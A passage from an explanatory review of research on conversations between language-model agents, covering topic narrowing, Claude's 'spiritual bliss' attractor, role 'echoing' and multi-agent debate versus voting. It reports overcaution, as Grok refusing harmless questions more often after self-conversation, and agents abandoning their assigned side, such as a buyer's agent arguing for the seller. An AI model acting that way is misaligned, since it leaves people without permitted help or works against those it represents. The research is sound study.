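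The comparison with Reddit is not entirely fair, because the Reddit threads had more than three contributors. When Kong and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap in distance shrank from 0.140 to 0.126 and the gap in normalised Vendi score from 0.313 to 0.225. They also ordered the comments by time, so replies from unrelated branches of a thread could follow each other, which probably makes the human text jump around more.

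More importantly, Reddit is an open system. Its users have had different lives and can read the news between comments. A closer human equivalent would be three very similar people shut in a room with no news.

### Thirteen ways to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried 13 interventions, usually with three runs per model. Only training for diversity reliably increased either measure of distance, and it did so by ruining the text.

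Kong and colleagues tried three changes to how the models produced their messages. They varied the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 2, but higher temperatures did not reliably take conversations farther from their openings. At 2, much of the text was gibberish, and separate runs of GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 became considerably more alike. Raising the limit on message length from 200 to 1,500 tokens also made runs more alike for three of the four models, perhaps partly because differences average out over longer passages. The third change penalised likely next tokens if they would make a message resemble recent ones. In tests with Llama 3 8B, the mean distance from the opening fell from 0.144 to 0.110 with this penalty.

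Changing the prompts did not help much either. One prompt told agents to treat their memories as a blacklist and to differ from them in at least three ways, such as topic, setting or style. Distance from the opening rose for all four models, by 0.019 to 0.089, but none of the increases was statistically reliable. Another prompt gave the agents the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", whose job was to stop ideas from merging. It reduced both measures for all four models, though not all of the reductions were statistically reliable. The roles may not have caused this, because the prompt also told every agent that it was an AI researcher at a brainstorming session, which gave all the runs the same subject. Personas based on the biographies of three well-known scholars didn't help.

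Kong and colleagues also changed the agents' memory. One version mixed old and recent memories and left out near-duplicates. It did not reliably take conversations farther from their openings, and it made separate runs more alike for two models. They also tried removing long-term memory altogether, but only with GPT-4o-mini. Conversations then stayed closer to their openings and separate runs became more alike, though only the second change was statistically clear.

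A group with one agent each from GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 ended 0.249 from its opening, within the range for single-model groups (0.219 to 0.405). Using five or ten agents did not reliably widen the conversations, although the groups of ten ran for only 30 rounds because of the cost. Moving the experiment to two other software frameworks, AutoGen and AgentSociety, did not reliably widen them either. Two models that their providers advertise as "uncensored" behaved much like the others.

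Another possible cause was sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the other party seems to believe. Kong and colleagues reduced it in Llama 3 8B by steering, which means shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. In testing, the model's bias toward answers that matched a person's stated views fell by 58%. The steered model would no longer even simply agree that 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations were no more varied than before. This makes sycophancy an unlikely main cause, although the bias test used separate survey questions rather than messages from other agents.

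In one intervention, the software added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts every 30 rounds but never stored them in memory. The conversation briefly moved away from its usual subjects and then returned to them. The experiment shows that occasional random interruptions don't have a lasting effect. Kong and colleagues recommend continually renewing such systems with new data, but this experiment didn't test a steady supply of relevant new evidence.

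The remaining intervention rewarded diversity directly. During the conversation, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote six possible continuations at each step and learned to favour those that were far from the opening, from recent rounds and from the other agents' messages. Distance from the opening rose by 0.403, a large increase, but the transcripts had turned into fragments of code, English and Chinese, and one run kept repeating "next step" in both languages. Most of the increase happened at the start. When Kong and colleagues measured from the second ten rounds instead of the first, it fell to 0.094 and was no longer statistically reliable.

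Separate runs also became less alike, because each one settled into its own kind of nonsense. This is a good example of the exploitable feedback that Schaul warns about.

Some of the other twelve interventions may still work, although none had a reliable benefit. With Phi-4, moving to AutoGen increased the mean distance from the opening by 0.200, which would roughly double a typical distance, but with only three runs the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Three runs are also few for comparing separate conversations, and in a separate check, doubling the number to six halved the uncertainty. The interventions clearly did not produce a large and consistent improvement across models, but moderate improvements could easily have gone undetected.

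### Copying from the transcript

Kong and colleagues think that the narrowing comes from the way models reuse their own context. Suppose three agents start by discussing several things, and the phrase "shared vision" happens to come up more than most:

1. The phrase enters every agent's context, as well as the memory from which the software can retrieve it later.
2. The next time an agent writes "shared", the model gives "vision" a higher probability, because the context contains examples of one following the other.
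3. The new message adds another example, which makes the phrase likelier still.
4. A word that came up only once has little support. Once it has dropped out of the recent dialogue, nothing prompts the models to use it again.

Components called induction heads probably do some of this copying. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. An induction head finds where the current token appeared earlier and raises the probability of whatever followed it. This is very useful in ordinary writing, for example when a model has to spell an unusual surname the same way throughout a document.

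To examine these heads, Kong and colleagues ran transcripts through Llama 3 8B and recorded its internal activity. They had first identified the induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. In the transcripts, the four strongest heads gave 21.4% of their attention to places where the most common continuation had appeared, compared with 12.9% to places where a different word had followed the same token. That continuation was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of 759 cases. The preference became slightly stronger as the conversation went on (p = 0.038).

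Kong and colleagues took the most common and the rarest words from the beginning of each conversation and recorded when each word last appeared. After 200 rounds, 92.2% of the common words were still in use, but only 17.4% of the rare ones were.

This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. Rare words from the first chapter of a novel are also less likely than common ones to appear in the last, so some of the difference would show up in any text. The models also kept introducing new words, so the loss of old ones did not shrink the vocabulary. The induction heads were active while the conversation narrowed, but that doesn't prove they caused the narrowing. A stronger test would be to switch them off during a conversation and see whether it stayed more varied.

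### How far the result reaches

In one condition, a single agent received the same instructions without the references to others, then read and continued its own text for 200 rounds. The text's distance from its opening levelled off much as it did in groups of three copies of the same model, with no reliable difference for any of the four models. In a closed system, then, feeding a model its own text is enough to produce this effect without conversation.

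The empty prompt also gave the agents nothing to find out, decide or build, so they had little reason to leave a subject once they had settled on it. We can therefore learn little from these results about a group trying to prove a theorem, which benefits from staying on one subject.

Groups with a task can converge too. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which agents developed labels for passages of text. The agents' wording and meaning became more alike over the rounds. Some of that convergence was success at the task, since agents who share a set of labels are supposed to agree on them.

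Kong and colleagues connect their findings to the data processing inequality and to theorems about systems that settle into a steady state. An earlier version of the paper said the inequality and theorems predict roughly what the experiments found. The latest version calls them analogies that rest on stronger assumptions. The more cautious wording is right, because the data processing inequality does not limit variety.

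In a useful test inspired by the steady-state idea, Kong and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds of each long conversation and used it to predict how far the last 50 would be from the opening. The predictions were off by 0.060 on average, so they were informative but not very precise. All three GPT-5.6 Terra conversations ended farther from the opening than predicted, by an average of 0.102.

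### Two base models that got stuck

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) found a much cruder kind of collapse. They connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, both base models, which continue text but have not been further trained to act as assistants. Each model read only the other's latest output, with no instructions or memory, and added at most 50 tokens. Each conversation began with one of 50 sentences from novels, news reports, scientific papers, Wikipedia and GPT-4o, and lasted 25 turns, with both models writing once per turn.

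In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models began repeating themselves and usually didn't stop. One conversation began with a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended in a list of places the speaker liked to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office and so on. The other 15 conversations avoided a loop, though some drifted off topic, for example by suddenly producing computer code.

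The set-up makes loops very likely. When a model's entire input is a few dozen tokens of repeated sentences, more of the same is a sensible continuation, and the model can't see anything earlier in the conversation that might break the repetition. Kong and colleagues' agents had a long history to draw on, and they kept changing their words while returning to the same subjects. The two experiments also used different measures. Maiti and colleagues compared each output with the one just before it, which detects a loop wherever it occurs. Measuring distance from the opening could easily miss the loop in the train-station conversation, because a list of shops is very different in meaning from an opening about a railway platform.

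The "uncensored" models that Kong and colleagues tested had been trained for role-play and creative writing, so those tests could not rule out such training as a cause of narrowing. The base models Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 had no assistant training, and they still got stuck repeating themselves. Repetition therefore doesn't require a model trained to please users, although the milder narrowing in Kong and colleagues' conversations could still have additional causes.

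None of these studies repeats the 1,000-round experiment exactly. The closest follow-up, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping team and studied 30,076 agents outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents' posts generally became less varied over several weeks, but a minority of agents stayed varied and distinctive. Those agents tended to have human users who valued novelty, gave them unusual material and stepped in with something new when the posts became repetitive.

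## Two models in conversation, with and without assigned roles

Two copies of one model can settle into much stranger patterns than the three-agent groups that Kong and colleagues studied. The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its later models no longer settled into quite the same pattern, but they still got stuck. Giving the participants roles or tasks doesn't reliably keep a conversation on course.

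### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes when it releases the model. The researchers gave the copies only an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". They wanted to see what the model would do with no person involved, as part of an early attempt to find out whether it might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

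In 90–100% of the conversations, the two copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages made of blank space. One typical conversation began with polite questions about how each model handles uncertainty and ended with the copies sending each other descriptions of silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It had not deliberately trained the model to do this, and people had already noticed the same behaviour in other Claude models.

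Anthropic's 90–100% range covers only the talk about consciousness. For the cosmic themes that followed, the card gives no percentage, only the word "most". Later accounts, including Ko and Geiping's, often apply the range to bliss itself, and a forum comment titled *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* gives about 100% for bliss.

Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji were spread much less evenly. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total, and more than 80% of conversations had none.

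In another version of the experiment, the models could end the conversation at any point, and they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed a lot of gratitude, but they usually stopped before the spiritual part began. The longer conversations therefore partly reflect a set-up in which neither copy could leave, so both had to keep producing messages even when they had nothing left to say.

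### Later Claude models got stuck in other ways

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, compares several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 30-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The conversations began with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

The usual topics differed greatly between models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance (46%), and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50%).

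The "uncertainty" category probably makes this change look larger than it was. The uncertainty was about Mythos Preview's own experience, and the model typically opened by asking the other copy what its experience was like. Another researcher could reasonably have classified many of these conversations as about consciousness.

The endings also changed. Spiritual bliss, which here meant long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations. Anthropic found none of it from the 4.5 generation onwards. Instead, 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's shrank to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview usually remained coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with repetitive discussion of their own failure to end. In one, the two copies wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye, then kept exchanging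 goodbyes even after one promised to let the other have the last word.

The newer models in this comparison still tended to get stuck, though no longer in bliss. Mythos Preview's loop is perhaps the most understandable, since it had no way to leave the conversation, and two people who couldn't hang up a phone call might also end up talking about the call.

These habits did not fade steadily from one model to the next. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation and Opus 4.5 used 0.2, but most of Opus 4.6's conversations ended in emoji. Anthropic suggests that the models have distinct "personalities" in these conversations, but leaves open whether these are more than trained habits of style.

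Some pairs did start by inventing a small task or question to work on together. They dropped it within a few turns.

The comparison may not apply to the newest Claude models. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on conversations between two models in their tables of contents.

### When the two partners are different models

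If each model gets stuck in its own way, it is unclear what two different models will do together. Ko and Geiping examined this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial social and policy questions. One agent had to support a statement and the other had to oppose it, each with a few prepared arguments. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired two different models.

Ko and Geiping used an embedding model to turn each message into a list of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for all messages on the same question. The result mostly reflected how a model argued rather than what the debate was about. When models debated themselves, their messages started in roughly the same region of this space and moved apart over the 20 turns. Each model's debates tended to end in their own region, regardless of the question.

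Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score, which needs some care. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above one as a sign of separation. But a score can't fall below one. Let *W*_A and *W*_B be the spreads of the two models' endpoints (the average squared distance from their own centre), and let *D* be the distance between the two centres. The score then works out as

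1 + *W*_B/*W*_A + *D*²/*W*_A

Two models would score 2 if their endpoints had the same centre and spread, even though nothing separated them. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

The score alone therefore doesn't establish that the endpoints are specific to each model, but other evidence suggests they are. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with new random draws, each model returned to regions similar to those it had reached before. The models' endpoints also separated when both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", so the pattern doesn't depend on making them argue. Kong and colleagues' classifier nearly always identified which model had written a conversation.

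When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. The figure varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart.

The partners did not usually meet halfway. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own usual endpoint (0) toward its partner's (1). On average, Claude Haiku moved least (0.266) and GPT-4.1 nano moved most (0.665). Every partner moved further toward Claude Haiku than Claude Haiku moved toward it, though the difference was very small for Qwen 3.5.

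Some of this apparent pull is probably chance. If a model's debate with itself happens to end unusually far from the partner's region, the next debate will probably end closer to that region, even if the partner has no influence. This effect is larger for models whose endings vary more, so these models will look easier to influence than they are.

The models also moved sideways from the line between their two usual endpoints, by 0.73 to 0.89 of the line's length on average. Chance again explains some of this, but it means that a mixed conversation isn't simply a blend of what each model does alone. These distances don't show whether the sideways movement contains any good ideas.

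Another model rated every message for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners began to do the same. Partners of GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative and least agreeable when it debated itself. Nvidia's Nemotron was forceful but agreed with nearly everything, as in an echo chamber.

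However, the models' stated opinions, measured after each turn by a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, did not simply grow more extreme. In the neutral discussions, each model settled at its own level, with Grok on the supportive side and Claude Haiku a little below the midpoint. In the debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they had to defend. GPT sometimes moved towards supporting the statement it was assigned to oppose, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

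A group that mixes models may therefore be less diverse than it looks. A developer who pairs a firm model with an easily influenced one could end up with two agents that argue like the firm one. The debates can't show whether this is good or bad, because the questions debated have no agreed answers.

### Bliss in other companies' models, and safer answers

Some models other than Claude also reach the spiritual bliss state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had seven models from six companies talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. The prompt told both copies that they were AI agents, had complete freedom and could explore whatever "calls to you". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku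 4.5 mostly didn't.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic, which found no bliss from that generation onwards. This may be largely because the two studies defined bliss differently. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a judge model sort each stage of a conversation into one of six phases, and they counted the last two, spiritual or meditative convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss. Exchanges of a few symbols could fall under symbolic compression, whereas Anthropic listed emoji exchanges separately. The prompts also differed, and the invitation to pursue whatever "calls to you" may encourage a certain tone. With five main conversations per model, it is hard to know how much each difference matters.

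Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how the conversations affected the models' later answers. They put a finished conversation into a model's context, then asked the model questions from a survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Without a conversation, the models rated the world lower on all four scales than people had when they took the same survey in earlier research. After a conversation, all four ratings rose. In a second survey, the models became less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations and more likely to say that truth and morality are relative.

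The models had received no evidence about the world in between, which is close to how an echo chamber works. Some of the shift could come from the prompt, but the conversation changed more of the survey answers than the prompt alone did.

Yet the same conversations made some models safer. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and biology, and a judge model decided whether each answer was safe. Without a prior conversation, five of the models gave safe answers to between 36% and 72% of the requests. All five gave more safe answers after talking to themselves. The increase was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, smaller for Grok and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. The two Claude models had almost no room to improve.

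A model could achieve this by refusing everything, so Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tried 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). After a conversation, Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these than before, but Grok refused about six times as many, so at least some of its apparent improvement was probably just caution. They could not run this check on Qwen because its providers had withdrawn the model.

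Safe answers increased more after conversations that reached bliss, but bliss may not be the cause. Most of the blissful conversations came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and most of the others from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so the comparison is largely between different models. A more useful clue is that DeepSeek also became harder to misuse after conversations that opened with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!". Talking at length in a calm and stable style may matter more than the spiritual content.

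Drift would be a problem in an agent that needs to finish a task, but it can also make a model less willing to help with something dangerous. That improvement doesn't show that the conversation produced knowledge, because the models could have recognised the harmful requests beforehand.

### Why the conversations drift

One explanation is that small biases grow when two models reflect them back and forth. Suppose each reply is 10% warmer than the message before it. After 30 replies, the conversation is more than 17 times as warm as it was at the start. If each reply were 5% cooler instead, about a fifth of the warmth would be left. Turing's analogy of the atomic pile applies here to enthusiasm instead of ideas. This compounding would explain why a slight preference that nobody notices in a short chat could dominate a long one, and why conversations that ended after seven turns didn't reach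 bliss.

But this explanation doesn't account for the direction in which a bias grows. Models also don't always amplify whatever they start with, since the opinions in Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions settled down instead of becoming extreme.

A model may build on its own messages even when its partner reflects nothing back. In a separate test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a user send the word "hi" over and over. After about seven confused replies, the model began inventing its own material, often a story that grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. One story featured eleven animals and a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or just "hi". The user had contributed nothing to build on, so the model must have been building on its own earlier messages. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding that a single agent's text levelled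 off much as the groups' did.

A second explanation is the assistant persona, the helpful character that developers train a model to adopt. If that character is trained to be warm, curious and appreciative, two models with no user to help will treat each other that way. This fits the differences between Claude generations, which presumably come at least partly from changes in training.

A nearly opposite version of this idea is that the character might wear off over a long conversation, because developers specify how the assistant should treat a user but not what it is like when there is no user. Ko and Geiping cite research that identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in models' internal activity along which they drift during long conversations, especially when they reflect on themselves. Strengthening the persona should make bliss more common if bliss is an excess of the persona, but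 rarer if bliss is what remains once the persona fades.

Training text about AI is a third possible explanation. Models are trained on a lot of fiction and argument in which machines wonder whether they are conscious, and two models may continue with that theme when the context shows that each is talking to another AI. This explains why the conversations start with consciousness better than why they end in Sanskrit and silence, although the training data also includes plenty of spiritual writing in which discussions of consciousness end that way.

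Bliss appeared in four companies' models, which counts against any cause peculiar to Anthropic but doesn't show whether the persona or the training text is responsible. As Lopez-Sola and colleagues note, models share much of their training data and have broadly similar assistant training, and some may have been trained on other models' outputs.

Several experiments could separate these explanations:

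- To test reflection, researchers could replace one copy with a partner that always replies politely but coolly. If the other copy still became ecstatic, mutual amplification could not be the main cause. They could also start conversations in a mildly irritable mood and see whether the irritation grows or the warmth returns.
- To test the persona, they could run the same conversations with versions of one model saved before, during and after its assistant training. They could also strengthen or weaken the model's internal activity along the Assistant Axis.
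- To test the influence of writing about AI, they could train otherwise identical models with and without such text. A much cheaper version would tell both copies that they are people waiting for a bus.

The evidence covers only parts of this question. Maiti and colleagues' base models got stuck without any assistant training, but what they got stuck on was lists of shops and offices. A persona may therefore still influence what a conversation gets stuck on.

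The most plausible account combines the three explanations. Copying from earlier messages explains why patterns persist and sometimes intensify, while a model's assistant training and pretraining text influence which pattern dominates. If so, we could learn quite a lot from an attractor about a model's training, but very little about consciousness or the cosmos.

### Whether a role or task keeps agents on course

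Giving the model a task reduces this kind of drift but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic also saw bliss in automated safety tests of Claude Opus 4, in which the model had a specific task or role. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns, whereas most of the open-ended conversations did so within 30. In one test, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began by describing hidden computer networks and ways to launder cryptocurrency, moved on to the "profound beauty" of the system, and ended with short lines of Zen-like verse.

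These tests don't represent ordinary work well. Some of the tasks were harmful, and a model pushed for many turns towards something it resists may change the subject because of that pressure. But agents with ordinary jobs can also drift off task, as Anthropic's shop agents did when they chatted through the night about eternal transcendence.

Agents can also abandon their assigned roles without turning to mysticism. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that mirrored their partners instead. For example, an agent meant to book a hotel room for a customer might start to talk as if it worked for the hotel. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 66 configurations in over 2,500 conversations, mostly about business transactions. The rate of echoing depended heavily on the model and the type of conversation, and reached 70% in the worst cases. Models that reason before they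 answer still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, and making them reason for longer didn't lower the rate.

Echoing usually appeared only after seven or more turns, which fits the idea that the context influences the model more as it fills up. The description of the agent's role makes up most of the context at the beginning, but later it is only a few lines among pages of dialogue, half of which the other agent wrote.

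This kind of drift can destroy information that the pair already had. Separate buyer and seller agents are useful because they have different goals and often know different things, such as the highest price the buyer can pay. If the buyer's agent starts arguing for the seller, the two may agree easily, but on worse terms for the customer. An observer who only checked whether the agents had agreed would count the conversation as a success.

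Better prompts did not eliminate echoing. The most effective remedy was having agents give some replies in a fixed structure instead of free text, which reduced echoing to 9%. A structured reply can serve as a reminder of an agent's role and aims at each step, but it adds no outside evidence to the conversation.

Such reminders can't correct every failure. Ko and Geiping's debaters had clear instructions about which side to take, and some still drifted towards neutral or the other side. Roles did not make Kong and colleagues' conversations more varied either. A role tells an agent how to speak, but it doesn't give the agent evidence of whether the conversation has gone wrong. A hotel's booking system would, by showing whether the customer has a room and what it cost.

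## Debates between models on questions with known answers

Maths problems and exam questions come with answer keys, unlike the questions in Ko and Geiping's debates, so researchers can check whether models that read each other's answers do better than models that work separately. A debating group usually beats a single model, but it has mostly done no better than a simple vote among models that never talked. Debate works better when the models can tell good answers from bad ones, and the most successful methods for teaching them to do this rely on an answer key during training.

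### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues helped to make multi-agent debate popular in 2023 with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. As the title suggests, they presented it as a way to get more accurate facts and better reasoning. A typical debate with five agents goes like this:

1. The software sends a question to each agent separately. Say three agents answer 42, one answers 36 and one answers 48.
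2. The software sends the question again, now with all five answers and the reasoning behind them, and each agent answers again.
3. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Each time, the agents see the answers from the round before.
4. The software counts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the group's answer.

The debate is a closed system because no outside information enters after the first step. A maths question contains everything needed to solve it, but on a medical question the agents depend on what they learned in training.

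A group of agents that debates a question also gets several attempts at it and a vote at the end. If the group beats a single agent, the extra attempts may explain the improvement. A fairer test of the discussion is to compare the debate's result with a vote on the agents' first answers, taken before any discussion.

### Voting without the debate

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran this test with five copies of a model on seven sets of questions: arithmetic, school maths problems, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and guessing which of two replies people had preferred. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For each model, the debate column uses the version of debate, out of nine, that had the best average.

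| Model and questions | One agent | Debate | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven sets | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other six sets | 70.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven sets | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other six sets | 60.2 | 67.4 | 69.7 |

Voting had the higher average for both models. With Qwen, its whole lead came from arithmetic, and the two methods were about equal on the other six sets. Debate was ahead on some sets, such as one of the common-sense tests, where Qwen scored 85.7% with debate and 83.0% with voting. These results don't show that voting is better in general, but they still count against debate, which takes much more computation. Five agents produce 15 answers in a two-round debate, compared with five in a vote.

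Longer debates didn't help. When every Qwen agent saw all the others' answers, the average score fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Versions in which one central agent combined the answers did worse than a Qwen agent working alone.

Choi and colleagues found similar results with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Voting scored 94.3% on school maths and the best debate scored 94.0%, and the two tied on a common-sense test. Giving the agents different professions had mixed results. A team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored up to 84.2% on medicine, against 82.4% for voting. On school maths, however, a team with a lawyer and an economist scored only 89.0%, against 93.7% for voting.

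### Why the average stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a martingale. This is a sequence of uncertain quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is the standard example. The gambler may get rich or go broke, but the average amount of money across many gamblers doesn't change.

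One mathematical model of debate represents each agent's belief as an urn of balls. If an agent's urn contains three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, the agent gives the right answer with probability 3/5. It then reads one answer from a peer with the same belief and adds a ball for that answer.

- With probability 0.6 the peer is right, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6, or 0.667.
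- With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6, or 0.5.

The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, exactly where it started. The same holds for every later step.

Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, so the belief settles at a level determined by chance. If agents who share this urn keep adding one answer at a time, 5 runs in 16 end with the wrong answer permanently in the majority, and the agents' opinions have become firm without any new reason to hold them.

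Now suppose that five agents with a belief of 0.6 answer independently and vote. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The vote is right 68.3% of the time, although each agent is right only 60% of the time. With 101 agents, the vote would be right about 98% of the time.

A debate can reduce this advantage even if it leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged. If each of the five agents adds all five answers to its urn and they then vote again, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, down from 68.3%. The agents have all added the same answers, so they now tend to be wrong at the same time. If they always agreed, the vote would be no more accurate than a single agent.

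This probably explains the arithmetic results for Qwen. A single agent was right 81.4% of the time, and arithmetic mistakes tend to produce many different wrong numbers, so the right number easily won a vote. After a debate the group scored 76%, much closer to the accuracy of one agent.

Voting can also fail, because it favours the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If each agent is right only 40% of the time on a yes/no question, a vote of five is right 31.7% of the time. The urn model gives no reason to expect debate to raise the group's accuracy in this case either.

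The neutral result assumes that an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it listens to, that every answer counts equally whatever argument comes with it, and that an agent learns nothing from the discussion beyond how many peers gave each answer. The last two assumptions leave out the main reason to hold a debate, which is that good arguments should be more convincing than bad ones. Even so, Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, as if the arguments hardly affected these fairly small models.

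### Ways to make debate better than neutral

Choi and colleagues showed how much better debate could be if agents kept their correct answers. Whenever an agent gave the right answer, the software froze it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for voting. This method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key. When the software used the majority's answer instead of the key, the two-round average was about 76.3%, slightly below voting alone.

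Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate can beat voting without an answer key, under different assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two theories. In Hu and colleagues' theory, agents try to infer a hidden concept that explains the answers they see. At least one first answer, called a correct seed, has to fit the true concept better than any false one.

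Suppose four agents give a wrong answer, A, with vague reasons, and a fifth gives the right answer, B, with a detailed solution. Each of the four replies is twice as likely if A is correct as if B is, so together they favour A by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. The fifth reply is 20 times as likely if B is correct. If A and B seemed equally likely at first, B is now ahead by 20 to 16, even though it would lose a vote 4–1.

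This breaks the assumption that every answer counts equally. It also requires agents to judge accurately how strongly each reply supports each idea, and models often can't. The theory also assumes that, given the hidden concept, an agent's next reply doesn't depend on what the others have said. That is hard to believe after the first round of a debate, when an agent may be repeating a peer. The theory would then count the same argument twice.

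Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should debate only when it is likely to help. In their system, one leader answers first and consults another agent only if the token probabilities of its answer suggest low confidence. The leader consults one peer at a time and makes the decision itself, so its belief need not match the group's average. This violates the first assumption of the neutral result. Skipping debate on easy questions, where it would add little, also saves money.

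#### Diverse first answers

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried starting debates with a wider range of answers. They sampled ten answers and chose five to include as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama.

Choosing a diverse set of starting answers doesn't change how agents update their beliefs, so the martingale remains. The set is more likely to include a right answer, but a smaller share of agents may start with it. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the chosen five contain at most two right answers, and the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%. In the urn model, that would make the debate less likely to settle on the right answer. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity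 helps relies on the assumption that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often as those with fewer, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

Debates that started from diverse answers beat voting on most tests, but they scored lower than voting with both models on the full version of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects (74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen, and 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama). In ordinary debates, the correlation between the diversity of the first answers and the gain from debating was only 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama.

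#### Confidence scores

Zhu and colleagues also had each agent rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. The assumption of equal weights no longer holds if confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight. In the urn with three right balls and two wrong ones, suppose right answers come with high confidence, so drawing a right ball adds two more right balls, while drawing a wrong ball adds only one more wrong ball. The average belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 0.629.

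Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues first trained them on questions with known answers. The training rewarded confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions not used in the training, Llama scored 35.2% with confidence-based debate and 29.0% with voting.

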